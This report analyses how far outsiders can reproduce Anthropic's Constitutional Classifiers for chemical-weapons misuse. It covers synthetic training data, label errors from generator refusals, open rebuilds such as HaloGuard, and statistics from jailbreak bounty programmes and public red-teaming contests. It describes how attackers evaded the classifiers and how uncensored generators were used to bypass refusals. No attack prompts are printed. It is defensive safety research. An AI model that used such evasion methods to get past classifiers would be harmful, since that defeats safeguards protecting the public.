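Sharma and colleagues trained one version of the classifier with the harmless half of the rules and one without, both on the same fixed pool of ordinary benign text. The gain of over 40% from the harmless rules therefore came on top of any benefit from that text. A team that collected many everyday conversations but skipped the harmless rules would miss this gain.

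Sharma and colleagues then removed the three lists in the harmless half one at a time. Removing any of them worsened performance, especially for the output classifier, but no single list mattered most for both classifiers. In preliminary experiments, they also reduced false positives by finding topics an earlier classifier had wrongly blocked, adding them to the harmless rules and retraining.

Outsiders can copy most of this process. Any commercial model will write questions and answers about soap, batteries or gardening, and outsiders can run the same retraining loop on public conversations. They would struggle to remake the examples about harmful topics outside chemistry, which include crimes such as fraud and hacking, because a commercial model would refuse to write some of them.

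Performance also rose with the amount of training data and, in general, with the number of augmentations. The published dataset sizes are only relative, so someone who rebuilds the data and gets a weak result can't tell whether the method failed or the dataset was too small. Extra augmentations could help less with a full dataset than they did in the published experiment, which used a quarter of the reference amount.

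Sharma and colleagues tested a method that needs no training data, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the rules and asking it to judge each conversation. Adding labelled examples to the prompt generally helped, but even with 32 of them the model did worse than their smaller fine-tuned classifiers. Current models may narrow that gap, but they would still cost more to run on every message than a small classifier.

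### How refusals turn into wrong labels

In this pipeline, the label seems to come from the instruction. If the developer asked for a harmful answer, the result goes into the training set as harmful, so a refusal that isn't filtered out is mislabelled. Sharma and colleagues warn that such examples can degrade the classifier, but they give no figures, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a team sends a generator 10,000 prompts that ask for harmful answers, and it refuses 60% of them, giving 4,000 harmful answers and 6,000 refusals. If the team's filter removes 90% of the refusals, 600 remain among 4,600 examples, so 13% of the dataset consists of refusals wrongly labelled "harmful". If the generator refuses only 2% of the prompts, the same filter leaves 20 refusals among 9,820 examples, and 0.2% of the labels are wrong.

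If the generator refuses a share $r$ of the prompts and the filter misses a share $m$ of the refusals, the share of wrong labels is

$$\frac{rm}{1 - r + rm}$$

The number of prompts does not appear in this formula, so generating more data doesn't lower the share of refusals. The team with the generator that refuses more often could match the other team's 9,800 harmful answers by sending 24,500 prompts, but 13% of its examples would still be refusals. To reduce that to 0.2%, it would need a filter that catches about 99.9% of refusals.

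The average can also hide where the errors are. A generator is likely to refuse most often on the most dangerous subjects. Suppose the 10,000 prompts are split evenly between acquiring materials and production, and the generator refuses 30% of the acquisition prompts and 90% of the production prompts. The overall refusal rate is still 60%.

| Category (invented figures) | Harmful answers | Refusals the filter misses | Share with the wrong label |
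|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 3,500 | 150 | 4% |
| Production | 500 | 450 | 47% |
| Total | 4,000 | 600 | 13% |

Almost half of the production examples would now train the output classifier to treat polite refusals as dangerous. It would then tend to flag harmless answers that contain similar phrases, so the developer would need a more lenient threshold. The input classifier can have a similar problem if the generator refuses to write the question.

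Some models also avoid a request without refusing it, by giving a general answer that leaves out the details. A filter that looks for refusals will miss such an answer. The answer then enters the training set labelled harmful, even though vague information is harmless under the published rules.

### Finding a model that will write the harmful half

A commercial model would refuse many of the requests needed to generate the data, and the provider's own classifiers might block others. Large providers also prohibit requests for help with chemical or biological weapons and can suspend accounts that make them. A researcher who sends thousands of such prompts looks much like an attacker to the provider. A helpful-only model would solve most of these problems, but developers normally keep theirs internal.

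A provider could make an exception for a team it trusts. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan, for example, allowed some users access without the blocking classifiers. But the model would keep its refusal training, so the team would still get refusals. Other teams would also find it difficult to repeat a rebuild that depended on special permission.

Open-weight models avoid the account problem because a team can run them on its own computers. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, used an "uncensored" copy of the open model GLM-4.7-Flash, chosen specifically to avoid refusals. They started with 1,000 labelled cases from four public safety datasets. The generator rewrote these cases as conversations, as logs of an AI agent using tools, and as logs of several agents working together. With the original prompts and answers, this gave 8,482 training examples. (The paper's own tables disagree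 here: one counts 1,000 generated conversations and another counts 2,000.)

Pham and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune an open guard model with 600 million parameters. They measured its performance by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On three benchmarks with formats or policies not in its training data, the model's average F1 rose from 23.6 to 68.7.

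Pham and colleagues also retrained the model with one type of example missing at a time. Removing the single-agent logs lowered F1 by about four points on two of the three benchmarks, while removing the prompts, the answers or the conversations lowered it by less than half a point. They conclude that agent logs are particularly important. That is plausible, but these logs make up 47% of the examples, so some of the drop may come from having less data.

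They did not repeat the process with the ordinary, refusing version of GLM-4.7-Flash. Their results therefore show that a guard model can learn from an uncensored generator's output, but not how much the uncensoring helped. The benchmarks cover general content moderation, agent behaviour and compliance with custom policies, and none tests chemical or biological weapons separately.

*SingGuard-NSFA*, by the SingGuard team at Ant Group (2026), instead used 74 open models to write training examples. Its classifiers protect AI agents against security threats, which it divides into 185 variants. Each model received the definition of each variant and wrote pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless but similar in wording. Like the harmless half of Anthropic's rules, the harmless examples force the classifier to learn more than vocabulary.

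Using so many generators makes refusals less damaging. The SingGuard team notes that some generators failed to produce valid risky examples for some variants, but others could fill the gap. A separate model then labelled every example without relying on the label the generator had been aiming for, and the team discarded any example where the two labels differed. This should catch most refusals, because the model would label a refusal in the risky set "no risk".

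After adding translations into 132 languages, the team had 935,405 examples of user queries and 274,034 of agent responses. It also published the instructions for the generators and the labelling model, and named the models it used. A group with enough hardware could therefore repeat the process closely, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for Constitutional Classifiers.

These numbers also allow a rough comparison with Anthropic's finding that more data helps. The SingGuard team generated one part of its data from the definitions alone and another by showing the generators earlier examples. For queries, nearly doubling the data from the first part (484,862 examples) to the full set raised F1 from 94.55 to 94.88 in the smallest model and from 96.70 to 96.95 in the largest. The scores were already high, so this doesn't contradict the larger gains that Sharma and colleagues saw, but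 it suggests that a rebuilder may reach a point where more synthetic data of the same kind is hardly worth making. The team did not vary the number of generators, so it is unclear whether 74 work better than five.

About 148,000 of the query examples concern malicious code and cyberattacks, which can cause severe harm, but no category covers chemical or biological weapons. Open models that write convincing examples of malicious code may not be able to do the same for weapons chemistry, where they may refuse more often or know too little.

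### Checking labels without experts

Deciding whether an answer would help someone make a weapon takes expert knowledge that few people have. Even Anthropic's pipeline, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, has no step in which experts check individual labels. Three of the paper's authors contributed expertise on the areas of harm, and they may have applied it mainly to the rules. An outside team would need at least that much help to write good rules and to recognise when a generator's confidently worded answer is nonsense.

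Models can do some of the checking. SingGuard used a second, larger model to relabel its whole dataset and again discarded examples where the labels disagreed. It kept a test example only if at least four of seven models agreed on the label. Two of those seven had also labelled the training data, so a high test score partly reflects how well the classifier has learned to imitate those two models.

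The team's largest model scored 96.95 on the query benchmark that the team generated itself, but 91.29 on one adapted from other groups' datasets, where about one in seven of its flags was wrong. The same seven models voted on the labels for both benchmarks, so neither score measures agreement with human experts.

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, have models argue about each label. Their method starts with a few unlabelled examples and a policy, such as that a customer-service assistant must never disclose employees' GPS locations. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini lists ways relevant cases could differ. The program randomly picks one of these variations and a label, and the model writes an example that fits the label but is close to the boundary between labels.

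A debate then tests the label. An "advocate" always defends it, while two judges assess the example for up to two rounds. The example enters the training set only if both judges agree with the intended label. Otherwise the generator revises it in response to their objections, and the method discards examples that keep failing. Of 1,350 debates for one task, over 30% did not produce immediate, lasting agreement with the label.

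A classifier trained on data checked by debate was right on 85% of human-labelled test examples, compared with 58% when the data were unchecked and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. Mazza and Levi balanced their test sets, so guessing would score about 50% and the unchecked data had taught the classifier very little. They think the single model did badly because it tended to reinforce its first judgement. The method deliberately produces borderline cases, where labels are most likely to be wrong, so skipping the check would probably do less harm in a pipeline with easier examples.

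The debate method would be harder to use for training data about weapons. Mazza and Levi tested four tasks: handling repeated messages, protecting employees' locations, checking whether a plan follows instructions, and recognising health advice. A commercial model will respond to all of these without refusing. For weapons chemistry, the judges might refuse to take part, or agree on a wrong answer because both lack information on the subject. Both judges were also copies of GPT-5-mini, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

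Even the ordinary tasks show some sign of this problem. The classifier that scored 85% on human-labelled examples scored 99% on synthetic ones. Humans had verified the synthetic test set as well, so the difference is probably because the synthetic examples resemble the training data and are easier to classify. A team rebuilding a weapons classifier would have little besides synthetic tests to evaluate it with, and could easily overestimate how well it works.

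### Calibration and cost

The lack of production traffic is less of a barrier than it might seem, because the false-positive limits for the chemical-weapons system apply to two public datasets, WildChat and OR-Bench. Sharma and colleagues used Claude.ai traffic only to measure refusals afterwards. Outsiders do lack Anthropic's private set of jailbreak attempts, which the rule for choosing thresholds also requires. Anyone rebuilding the system would also need to keep the WildChat conversations used for calibration out of the benign training pool, since a classifier will make fewer mistakes on text it has already seen.

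Cost is harder to judge because the size of Anthropic's dataset is unknown, but the outside projects give a rough range. Pham and colleagues' examples average 711 tokens and total about 6 million. Generating that much text with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, when Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens, would have cost about $90, not counting the instructions sent to the model. Mazza and Levi used only 1,000 examples per task, although each example needed several calls to a model.

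Two large models labelled each of the roughly 1.2 million examples in SingGuard's final dataset. That took at least 2.4 million labelling runs, not counting discarded examples. A large company can afford this, but most academic groups can't.

Long attacks raise the cost further. Sharma and colleagues' full dataset evidently included examples of more than 100,000 tokens, because they left such examples out in one experiment. One example of that length contains as much text as 140 average examples from Pham and colleagues. Someone rebuilding the dataset could omit these long examples, but the resulting classifier would have no training on very long conversations.

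### Harmful text that researchers cannot simply post

A good training set for a weapons classifier would be a collection of detailed harmful answers, sorted by subject and checked for quality. Better training data might also be more useful to an attacker, though how much a release would help is a separate question. A university group that built such a dataset would have the same reasons as Anthropic to withhold it, so a third group still couldn't rerun the work or find out why two rebuilds gave different results.

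Ordinary content policies don't have this problem. Mazza and Levi released their code and datasets, which contain little that is more harmful than an assistant revealing a location. Pham and colleagues also plan a public release, but because their data include harmful instructions, they recommend warnings and, where necessary, access controls.

Pham and colleagues also reduce the risk by prompting the generator to redact dangerous details or describe them only in general terms, even though it would not refuse to write them out. This seems sensible for their purpose, since a guard model can often recognise that an agent has leaked a password even when the password is redacted.

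The same approach could fail for chemical weapons, where whether an answer is labelled harmful depends on how detailed it is. An answer with every specific removed might look just like the vague information that Anthropic's published rules allow. A classifier trained to label such answers harmful would block legitimate general questions, and its training data would contain none of the detailed answers it is supposed to stop. Complete open systems face this problem too, and published workarounds for the missing data have so far mostly avoided it by working in less dangerous domains.

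## Open rebuilds and how close they come

The most direct open rebuild of Constitutional Classifiers is HaloGuard, a family of open-weight guard models from the company Astroware. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, S and Lenin, 2026) describes the July release as the first open-weight implementation of Anthropic's approach. HaloGuard scores well on public tests of general content moderation. But its developers have not published a separate score for weapons questions or any results from people trying to break it, and Anthropic's main claims are about these two things. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead applies written rules that the user supplies at run time, so a new policy needs no new training data.

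### How HaloGuard fixes both sides of a boundary

HaloGuard 1.0 checks only the user's prompt, before the main model answers, so its harmful training examples are requests. These take little expertise to generate, because a request for a weapon recipe contains far less dangerous knowledge than the recipe itself. This makes HaloGuard 1.0 much easier to build than a full copy of Anthropic's system.

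The rules consist of 46 policies, 29 on harmful subjects, from chemical weapons to copyright infringement, and 17 on ordinary ones such as programming and creative writing. Together, the policies contain 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, and the pipeline generates examples for each subcategory. Anthropic's published example covers one subject in a few short lists.

Before generating any data, Sangameswaran and colleagues defined the harmful and harmless sides of each policy. For each harmful subcategory, they listed the words it shares with innocent requests and the innocent uses most easily confused with it. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the innocent uses include forensic reports and fire-science lessons. For chemical weapons, the harmless side covers treaties, laboratory safety, decontamination and history.

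The pipeline turns these lists into pairs of near misses:

1. It retrieves a real prompt on the subject, often from a public dataset, as a model for length and tone.
2. In a single call, a generator writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin that keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible.
3. The twin takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as legal, historical or clinical. Its specification names four to six real laws, cases or incidents and rules out operational detail.
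4. A judge model compares each record with the rules and rewrites it if it has drifted.
5. The software assigns both twins and all their translations to the same part of the dataset, so the test set never contains the twin of a training example.

HaloGuard's harmful and harmless examples share vocabulary, as in SingGuard's paired data, which keeps the classifier from relying on words such as "accelerant". Sangameswaran and colleagues also apply the same disguises, including role play and encodings, to both kinds of example. Anthropic's prompt wrapper includes an instruction to flag even harmless ciphers, so HaloGuard should block fewer innocent coded messages, but it has to interpret them.

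The finished dataset has 1,259,451 records, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are ordinary. Sangameswaran and colleagues used it to fine-tune two open Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. About 37% of the training data is in English, and the rest consists of translations into 46 languages. The translating models, too, refused some harmful prompts, typically 5% to 20% in each language. One refusal in Swahili got past an English keyword filter and into the data with a harmless label. The team then added a filter that compares the meaning of each translation with a set of known refusals.

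Training the smaller model took eight hours on two H100 GPUs, and the larger one took 31. Most academic groups could afford that, so the data are the main obstacle to repeating the work.

### HaloGuard's scores

Sangameswaran and colleagues compared their models with eight open guards on seven public benchmarks of harmful and harmless prompts. Their smaller model had an average F1 of 90.9, and their larger one 92.1. The best of the eight, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard-Qwen, averaged 87.0.

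These tests are not entirely independent of the training data. The team used prompts from the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks as style models and difficult examples, although it says it never used the test portions. The averages below, calculated from the published scores, separate these four benchmarks from the other three.

| Model | Parameters | Four benchmarks used in training | Other three | All seven |
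|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 89.5 | 95.5 | 92.1 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 billion | 88.5 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 84.1 | 90.9 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 83.8 | 89.4 | 86.2 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 82.5 | 90.2 | 85.8 |

The smaller HaloGuard leads PolyGuard-Qwen by about 4.4 points on the first group of benchmarks and 3.2 on the second, so familiarity with the benchmarks probably explains only a small part of the lead. The lead on the second group comes entirely from OpenAI's moderation dataset, since the two models tie on the other two tests. Newer competitors are closer. A later report by the HaloGuard team lists Shieldstral at 88.9 and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard at 88.1, both tested by another team on the same benchmarks.

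The smaller HaloGuard misses 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless ones. The 4.3% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because benchmarks contain many more borderline prompts than live traffic. Sangameswaran and colleagues think the true miss rate is closer to 3.1%. They reviewed 1,420 errors and attributed 51.5% of them to wrong benchmark labels. Some of their examples are convincing, such as a request for a joke about men that was labelled harmful. But they judged the labels against their own constitution, so the corrected rate partly measures how closely the model's classifications match their own judgments.

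HaloGuard is less reliable outside English. On PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, its two models score 86.1 and 88.0, compared with 87.1 for PolyGuard-Qwen. In a breakdown by language group, the smaller model wrongly flags 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. Sangameswaran and colleagues treat this breakdown as a second, internal evaluation and find it reassuring that its average matches the PolyGuardPrompts score. However, weighting each group by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts gives exactly the published averages for both models, so the two are probably the same test. If so, "Indic" means only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" only Thai, and there is little evidence of how the models perform in most of the 46 languages.

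### What Astroware released

The smaller model's weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The model card, Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, includes sample code for running the model, a short prompt that defines "safe" and "unsafe", and the names of the 29 harmful categories. The technical report outlines the constitution and includes an extract from its violence policy.

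The model card has no links to the full constitution, the training data or the code that generated them. Astroware calls its safety dataset proprietary in the card for an earlier model, *Halo4B-guard-alpha*. Sangameswaran and colleagues conclude that their release lets others "inspect the constitution" and "rerun the pipeline", but the materials on the card are only enough for an outsider to run the classifier.

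The published descriptions also conflict. According to the technical report, the team adjusted all the weights of the smaller model and gave each category its own threshold. On the smaller model's card, Astroware says it used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and a single threshold of 0.65 for every category. On the card for the larger model, *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, Astroware attributes the smaller model's results to a threshold of 0.50. The larger model's false positive rate is 3.5% in one part of the report and 4.7% in another, and Astroware notes on the card that it could not reconcile the two figures.

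Because the weights are open, anyone can run the smaller model on the public benchmarks at both thresholds and see which one gives the published error rates. Outsiders can't do this for Anthropic's classifiers. The weights are less help with the discrepancy over training, so anyone trying to repeat the training would have to guess which description is correct.

### Severe harm and human attackers

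Three of HaloGuard's 29 policies on harmful content cover chemical, biological, and radiological or nuclear weapons. Sangameswaran and colleagues place them in the strictest of four risk tiers, which leaves little room for harmless exceptions, but do not publish a separate score for them. The miss rate for weapons could therefore be much lower or much higher than the overall rate.

The team describes a weekly red-teaming competition in which people spend four days attacking an AI agent protected by HaloGuard, and the developers spend the next three retraining the guard on the successful attacks. This could eventually produce good evidence, but the report contains no results from the competition, and the team leaves measuring the trend in robustness to future work. It is unclear whether the competition influenced the released models. The report says that the protocol "continuously hardens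 the guard", but a project member's funding proposal on Manifund, *contamination safe continual learning for ai guard models*, describes HaloGuard 1.0 as "trained as a static release".

The benchmark scores can't fill this gap because they measure how accurately the guard labels a fixed set of prompts, whereas Anthropic's testers could keep changing theirs. A guard can label nearly all of the fixed prompts correctly and still fail against someone who keeps trying.

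### Adding an output guard

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) extends the project to the model's answers. The second guard uses the same constitution and scores an answer at every token, so it can stop the text partway through. It also takes the prompt into account, so it is more like Anthropic's 2026 exchange classifier than the 2025 output classifier. The team needed harmful answers this time and got them from models "with reduced safety tuning".

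The first version learned to rely on the prompt rather than the answer. Almost 98% of the harmful answers in its 478,532 training examples were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well without using the answer. To test for this shortcut, Lenin and colleagues built 332 pairs in which the same prompt had one safe answer and one that turned harmful partway through. The guard correctly stopped only the harmful answer in just 13.9% of pairs. It stopped both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never stopped only the safe answer, a mistake that Lenin and colleagues argue a guard using the answers would occasionally have made. Anthropic's exchange classifier could in principle learn the same shortcut, and matched pairs would be a way to check with little effort.

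The team then trained the guard on another 106,043 answers, in which each safe answer had a harmful twin for the same prompt. Two failed attempts along the way are useful to other rebuilders:

- Relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe, without adding harmful twins, halved the false positive rate but lowered the share of harmful answers caught by 17 points. The guard had started to treat whole topics as safe. This supports Anthropic's practice of generating both a harmful and a harmless answer to each question.
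- When the twins came from different generators, accuracy on the matched pairs jumped to 88%, but the average benchmark score rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think the guard was partly recognising each generator's writing style.

The second failure matters for anyone without a helpful-only model, because the obvious workaround is to take harmless answers from a commercial model and harmful ones from an uncensored model. A classifier trained on those answers can learn to tell the two models apart by style instead of learning what makes an answer harmful.

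The final guard averages 83.6 F1 on six benchmarks of model answers, level with the best open guards that wait for the complete answer (83.57). But Lenin and colleagues designed the extra training data around the first version's mistakes, including those on the same six benchmarks. They screened out copies and near-copies of the test items, so the guard did not memorise the answers, but it was still trained on the weaknesses that the tests had exposed. They also chose its thresholds on the benchmarks. Choosing them on one half and testing on the other gives 83.3, which corrects for the choice of thresholds but not for the targeted training data.

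Without the corrective data, the guard averaged 72.8, below 13 of the 17 open guards in the comparison. That may be the better estimate of what the basic recipe achieves on answers. On new material, the final version would probably score between 72.8 and its reported average, but only a fresh benchmark would show where. On WildGuardTest, one of the six benchmarks, even the final version misses 30.1% of harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues extend the weekly competition to the new guard but again report no results from it.

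### Reading the rules at run time

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, working with ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools. The model comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b, named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. A developer gives the model a written policy and a piece of content. The model reasons in text about how the policy applies and then produces a label. The developer can change what gets blocked by editing the policy.

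Prompting a model with the chemical-weapons rules that Anthropic published avoids most of the problems with synthetic data. An outsider could have a classifier running the same day, without generating any harmful examples. It may not work well, though, since Sharma and colleagues got weak results when they prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the rules.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses multi-policy accuracy as its main measure. The model receives several policies at once, and a test item counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly for every policy.

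| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the safeguard training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the safeguard training | 32.1% |

These percentages understate how accurately the models judge individual policies. A model that judged each policy correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven policies right only 48% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy per policy from its scores. The comparison between models is more informative. The extra training added 11 to 14 points, but OpenAI has a better classifier that it did not release.

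OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says the model is slow and takes a lot of compute to run on everything, so with Safety Reasoner, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what to check and sometimes runs the check in the background. Both limitations favour Anthropic's approach of training a dedicated classifier for a narrow, high-stakes domain. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can misstate the policy, which makes that reasoning an unreliable record of why the model blocked something.

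The weights are available under Apache 2.0, with a usage policy. OpenAI has not released Safety Reasoner, the training data, or the policies and labelled examples used for the accuracy figures, so outsiders can't repeat the main evaluation. OpenAI also tested the models on its public moderation dataset, but it applied internal policies that the report doesn't include.

The report has no classification test for chemical or biological weapons, and OpenAI says it added no biological or cybersecurity data in training. The report's jailbreak tests use the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, and measure whether they produce unsafe answers. Another chat test may be more relevant to their weaknesses as guards. When a user's message tried to override the system's instructions, the 20b model resisted 51.2% of the time, down from 63.9% before the safeguard training. A guard model has to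 read hostile text, some of which an attacker could aim at the guard itself. OpenAI did not test whether this weakness carries over to classification.

### Earlier guards and other laboratories

Open guard models existed well before Anthropic's paper on Constitutional Classifiers. Llama Guard, from 2023, and WildGuard, from 2024, classify both prompts and answers, and WildGuard also labels refusals. WildGuard's training data include synthetic examples, but neither team generated its data from a constitution, so these models don't show whether Anthropic's method can be reproduced.

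Newer open guard models have mostly overtaken earlier ones such as WildGuard. Qwen3Guard, from 2025, covers 119 languages and has versions that score answers token by token. In Lenin and colleagues' comparison on model answers, its best versions average 83.6 across six benchmarks, against 81.4 for WildGuard and 70.5 for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard scores highest on the benchmark that tests harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

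Hugging Face's 2024 open reproduction of Constitutional AI repeated Anthropic's older method for training the assistant itself, so it provides no evidence on whether the classifiers work. The HaloGuard reports are a more useful starting point for someone who wants to build a constitution-based classifier today.

Google DeepMind's 2026 work on production probes for Gemini is closer to the newer half of Anthropic's design. It can show whether probes are practical on another company's model. But Gemini is closed too, so outsiders can't run its probes or Claude's.

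Superagent, a company that makes guard models for security threats, is more open about data than HaloGuard. It says on its page *open weight models* that it publishes the training dataset alongside the models, which gives users a better chance of retraining the model they downloaded. Its licence is less permissive than HaloGuard's. Users must accept its terms before downloading the weights, and commercial use needs a separate licence.

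### Method or result

HaloGuard reproduces much of Anthropic's method. A different team wrote its own rules, turned them into synthetic data and trained working classifiers on a different base model. This is good evidence that the general recipe works for content moderation, at least for prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard shares only the idea of classifying by written rules and omits Anthropic's central step of turning those rules into training data.

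None of these projects reproduces Anthropic's published result. That would require a classifier for a narrow weapons domain, a capable model behind it, determined attackers and a low refusal rate on ordinary traffic. Running HaloGuard on Anthropic's tests wouldn't show whether it matches that result, because the two classifiers were trained to block different requests. HaloGuard was trained to treat a request for a phishing email as harmful, while Anthropic trained its chemical-weapons classifier to let the same request through.

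| Project | Method matched | Materials released | Harm domain | Human red teaming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025), for comparison | Original | Technical paper with one example of the rules | Chemical weapons in the later automated tests; CBRN in the human tests | Yes, an estimated 3,000 hours or more | Over 95% of automated jailbreaks blocked |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | Rules, synthetic data and input classifier | Weights, guard prompt, outline of the rules | 29 harmful policies, with no separate CBRN score | Protocol described, no results | Average F1 of 90.9 and 92.1 on seven prompt benchmarks |
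| HaloGuard 2.0 | Rules, synthetic data and streaming output classifier | Weights | Same constitution, with no separate CBRN score | Protocol described, no results | Average F1 of 83.6 on six answer benchmarks, after training aimed at errors on them |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Written rules only, applied at run time | Weights | Any policy the user writes; no CBRN classification test | None reported | Multi-policy accuracy of 46.3% and 43.6% |

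## Whether the robustness results can be checked

Unlike the developers of the open rebuilds, Anthropic has published results from people trying to break its classifiers. The papers give counts of testers, queries and successful attacks, so outsiders can check some of the statistics. They can't check the grading, because Anthropic has published only one of the ten questions from its main 2025 test, with that question's rubric and a few answers. The 2026 counts are too small to support some of the comparisons between designs.

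### The 2025 bounty programme

Anthropic ran its first paid programme through HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security testers. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, using Claude 3 Opus to score applicants for effort, skill and ethics. They estimate that 183 of those invited were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The testers all had the same ten questions, knew the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak.

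None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, although nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports.

Some features of the programme made the test harder for the classifiers than a real attack. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed, feedback a real attacker would not get. But testers earned their reward for answers with only half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

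The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into time slots and counted every slot in which a tester sent a query. They chose the slot length that best matched the hours 69 testers reported in a survey. This gave a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. If testers overstated their hours, the whole estimate is too high.

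Sharma and colleagues also ran a random 10% of the programme's prompts through several versions of the system. A helpful-only model gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to avoid the classifiers. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The classifiers stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but about 84% of the prompts would have failed even without safeguards.

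To estimate what these results mean for a real weapons project, Sharma and colleagues modelled a process of 50 steps that must all succeed. In the model, a fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and an answer with half the detail gives 50%. They assumed, based on their best tester, that an attacker gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and one with half the detail otherwise. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from 7.7% with an unguarded model to about 0.0002%, a factor of about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but its result depends heavily on the assumption that attackers can't retry a failed step. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could probably recover from some errors, and present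 the model only as an illustration.

### From the prototype to a practical system

All the results from human testers in the 2025 paper come from the prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. They show that classifiers can withstand a lot of effort to break them when the developer accepts a refusal rate too high for any product a company could sell.

For the practical version, the paper relies mainly on the automated tests, in which the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement. The 4.4% is more impressive because a jailbreak counted as successful if it drew out a quarter of the detail an unguarded model would give, compared with half in the bounty programme. But the prompts were fixed, as in HaloGuard's benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform against attackers who adapt.

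The source of the 4.4% is also unclear. Anthropic's announcement describes a test on 10,000 prompts, while Sharma and colleagues say the result came from attempts they held out from training, and their held-out set contained 5,681. They also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset. If that dataset included the test prompts, the result is too favourable, though probably not by much, since they had only two thresholds to adjust.

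The best public evidence of how well a practical version withstands human attackers comes from a demonstration Anthropic ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

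Anthropic judged one of these four attacks to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. It decided that the other two did not meet the contest's definition, although both had produced detailed answers to all eight questions. The demonstration therefore produced one, two or four universal jailbreaks, depending on how strict the definition is.

The practical version refused less, which may partly explain why it failed and the prototype survived, but the demonstration also had fewer questions, a narrower subject and an automated grader that gave participants quick feedback. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the attacks.

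The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic calculated that fixing these errors would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. Success in the contest required answering every question, so even one changed outcome could matter a great deal. Anthropic therefore regraded the two participants who had stopped one question short.

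### Counting vulnerabilities in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also tested their four systems with human attackers and compared the number of high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that answer more than five of the eight questions) per thousand queries. They give no margins of error for these rates, but approximate ones can be calculated from the counts. The 95% intervals below assume a Poisson model, in which vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant average rate.

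| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers (2025 design, new implementation) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with probe (production system) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

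For the exchange classifier, a campaign that finds 7.2 vulnerabilities on average would still find two or fewer 2.5% of the time. One that finds 0.24 on average would find two or more 2.5% of the time. Dividing 0.24 and 7.2 by 226, the number of queries in thousands, gives the interval of 0.001 to 0.032 vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

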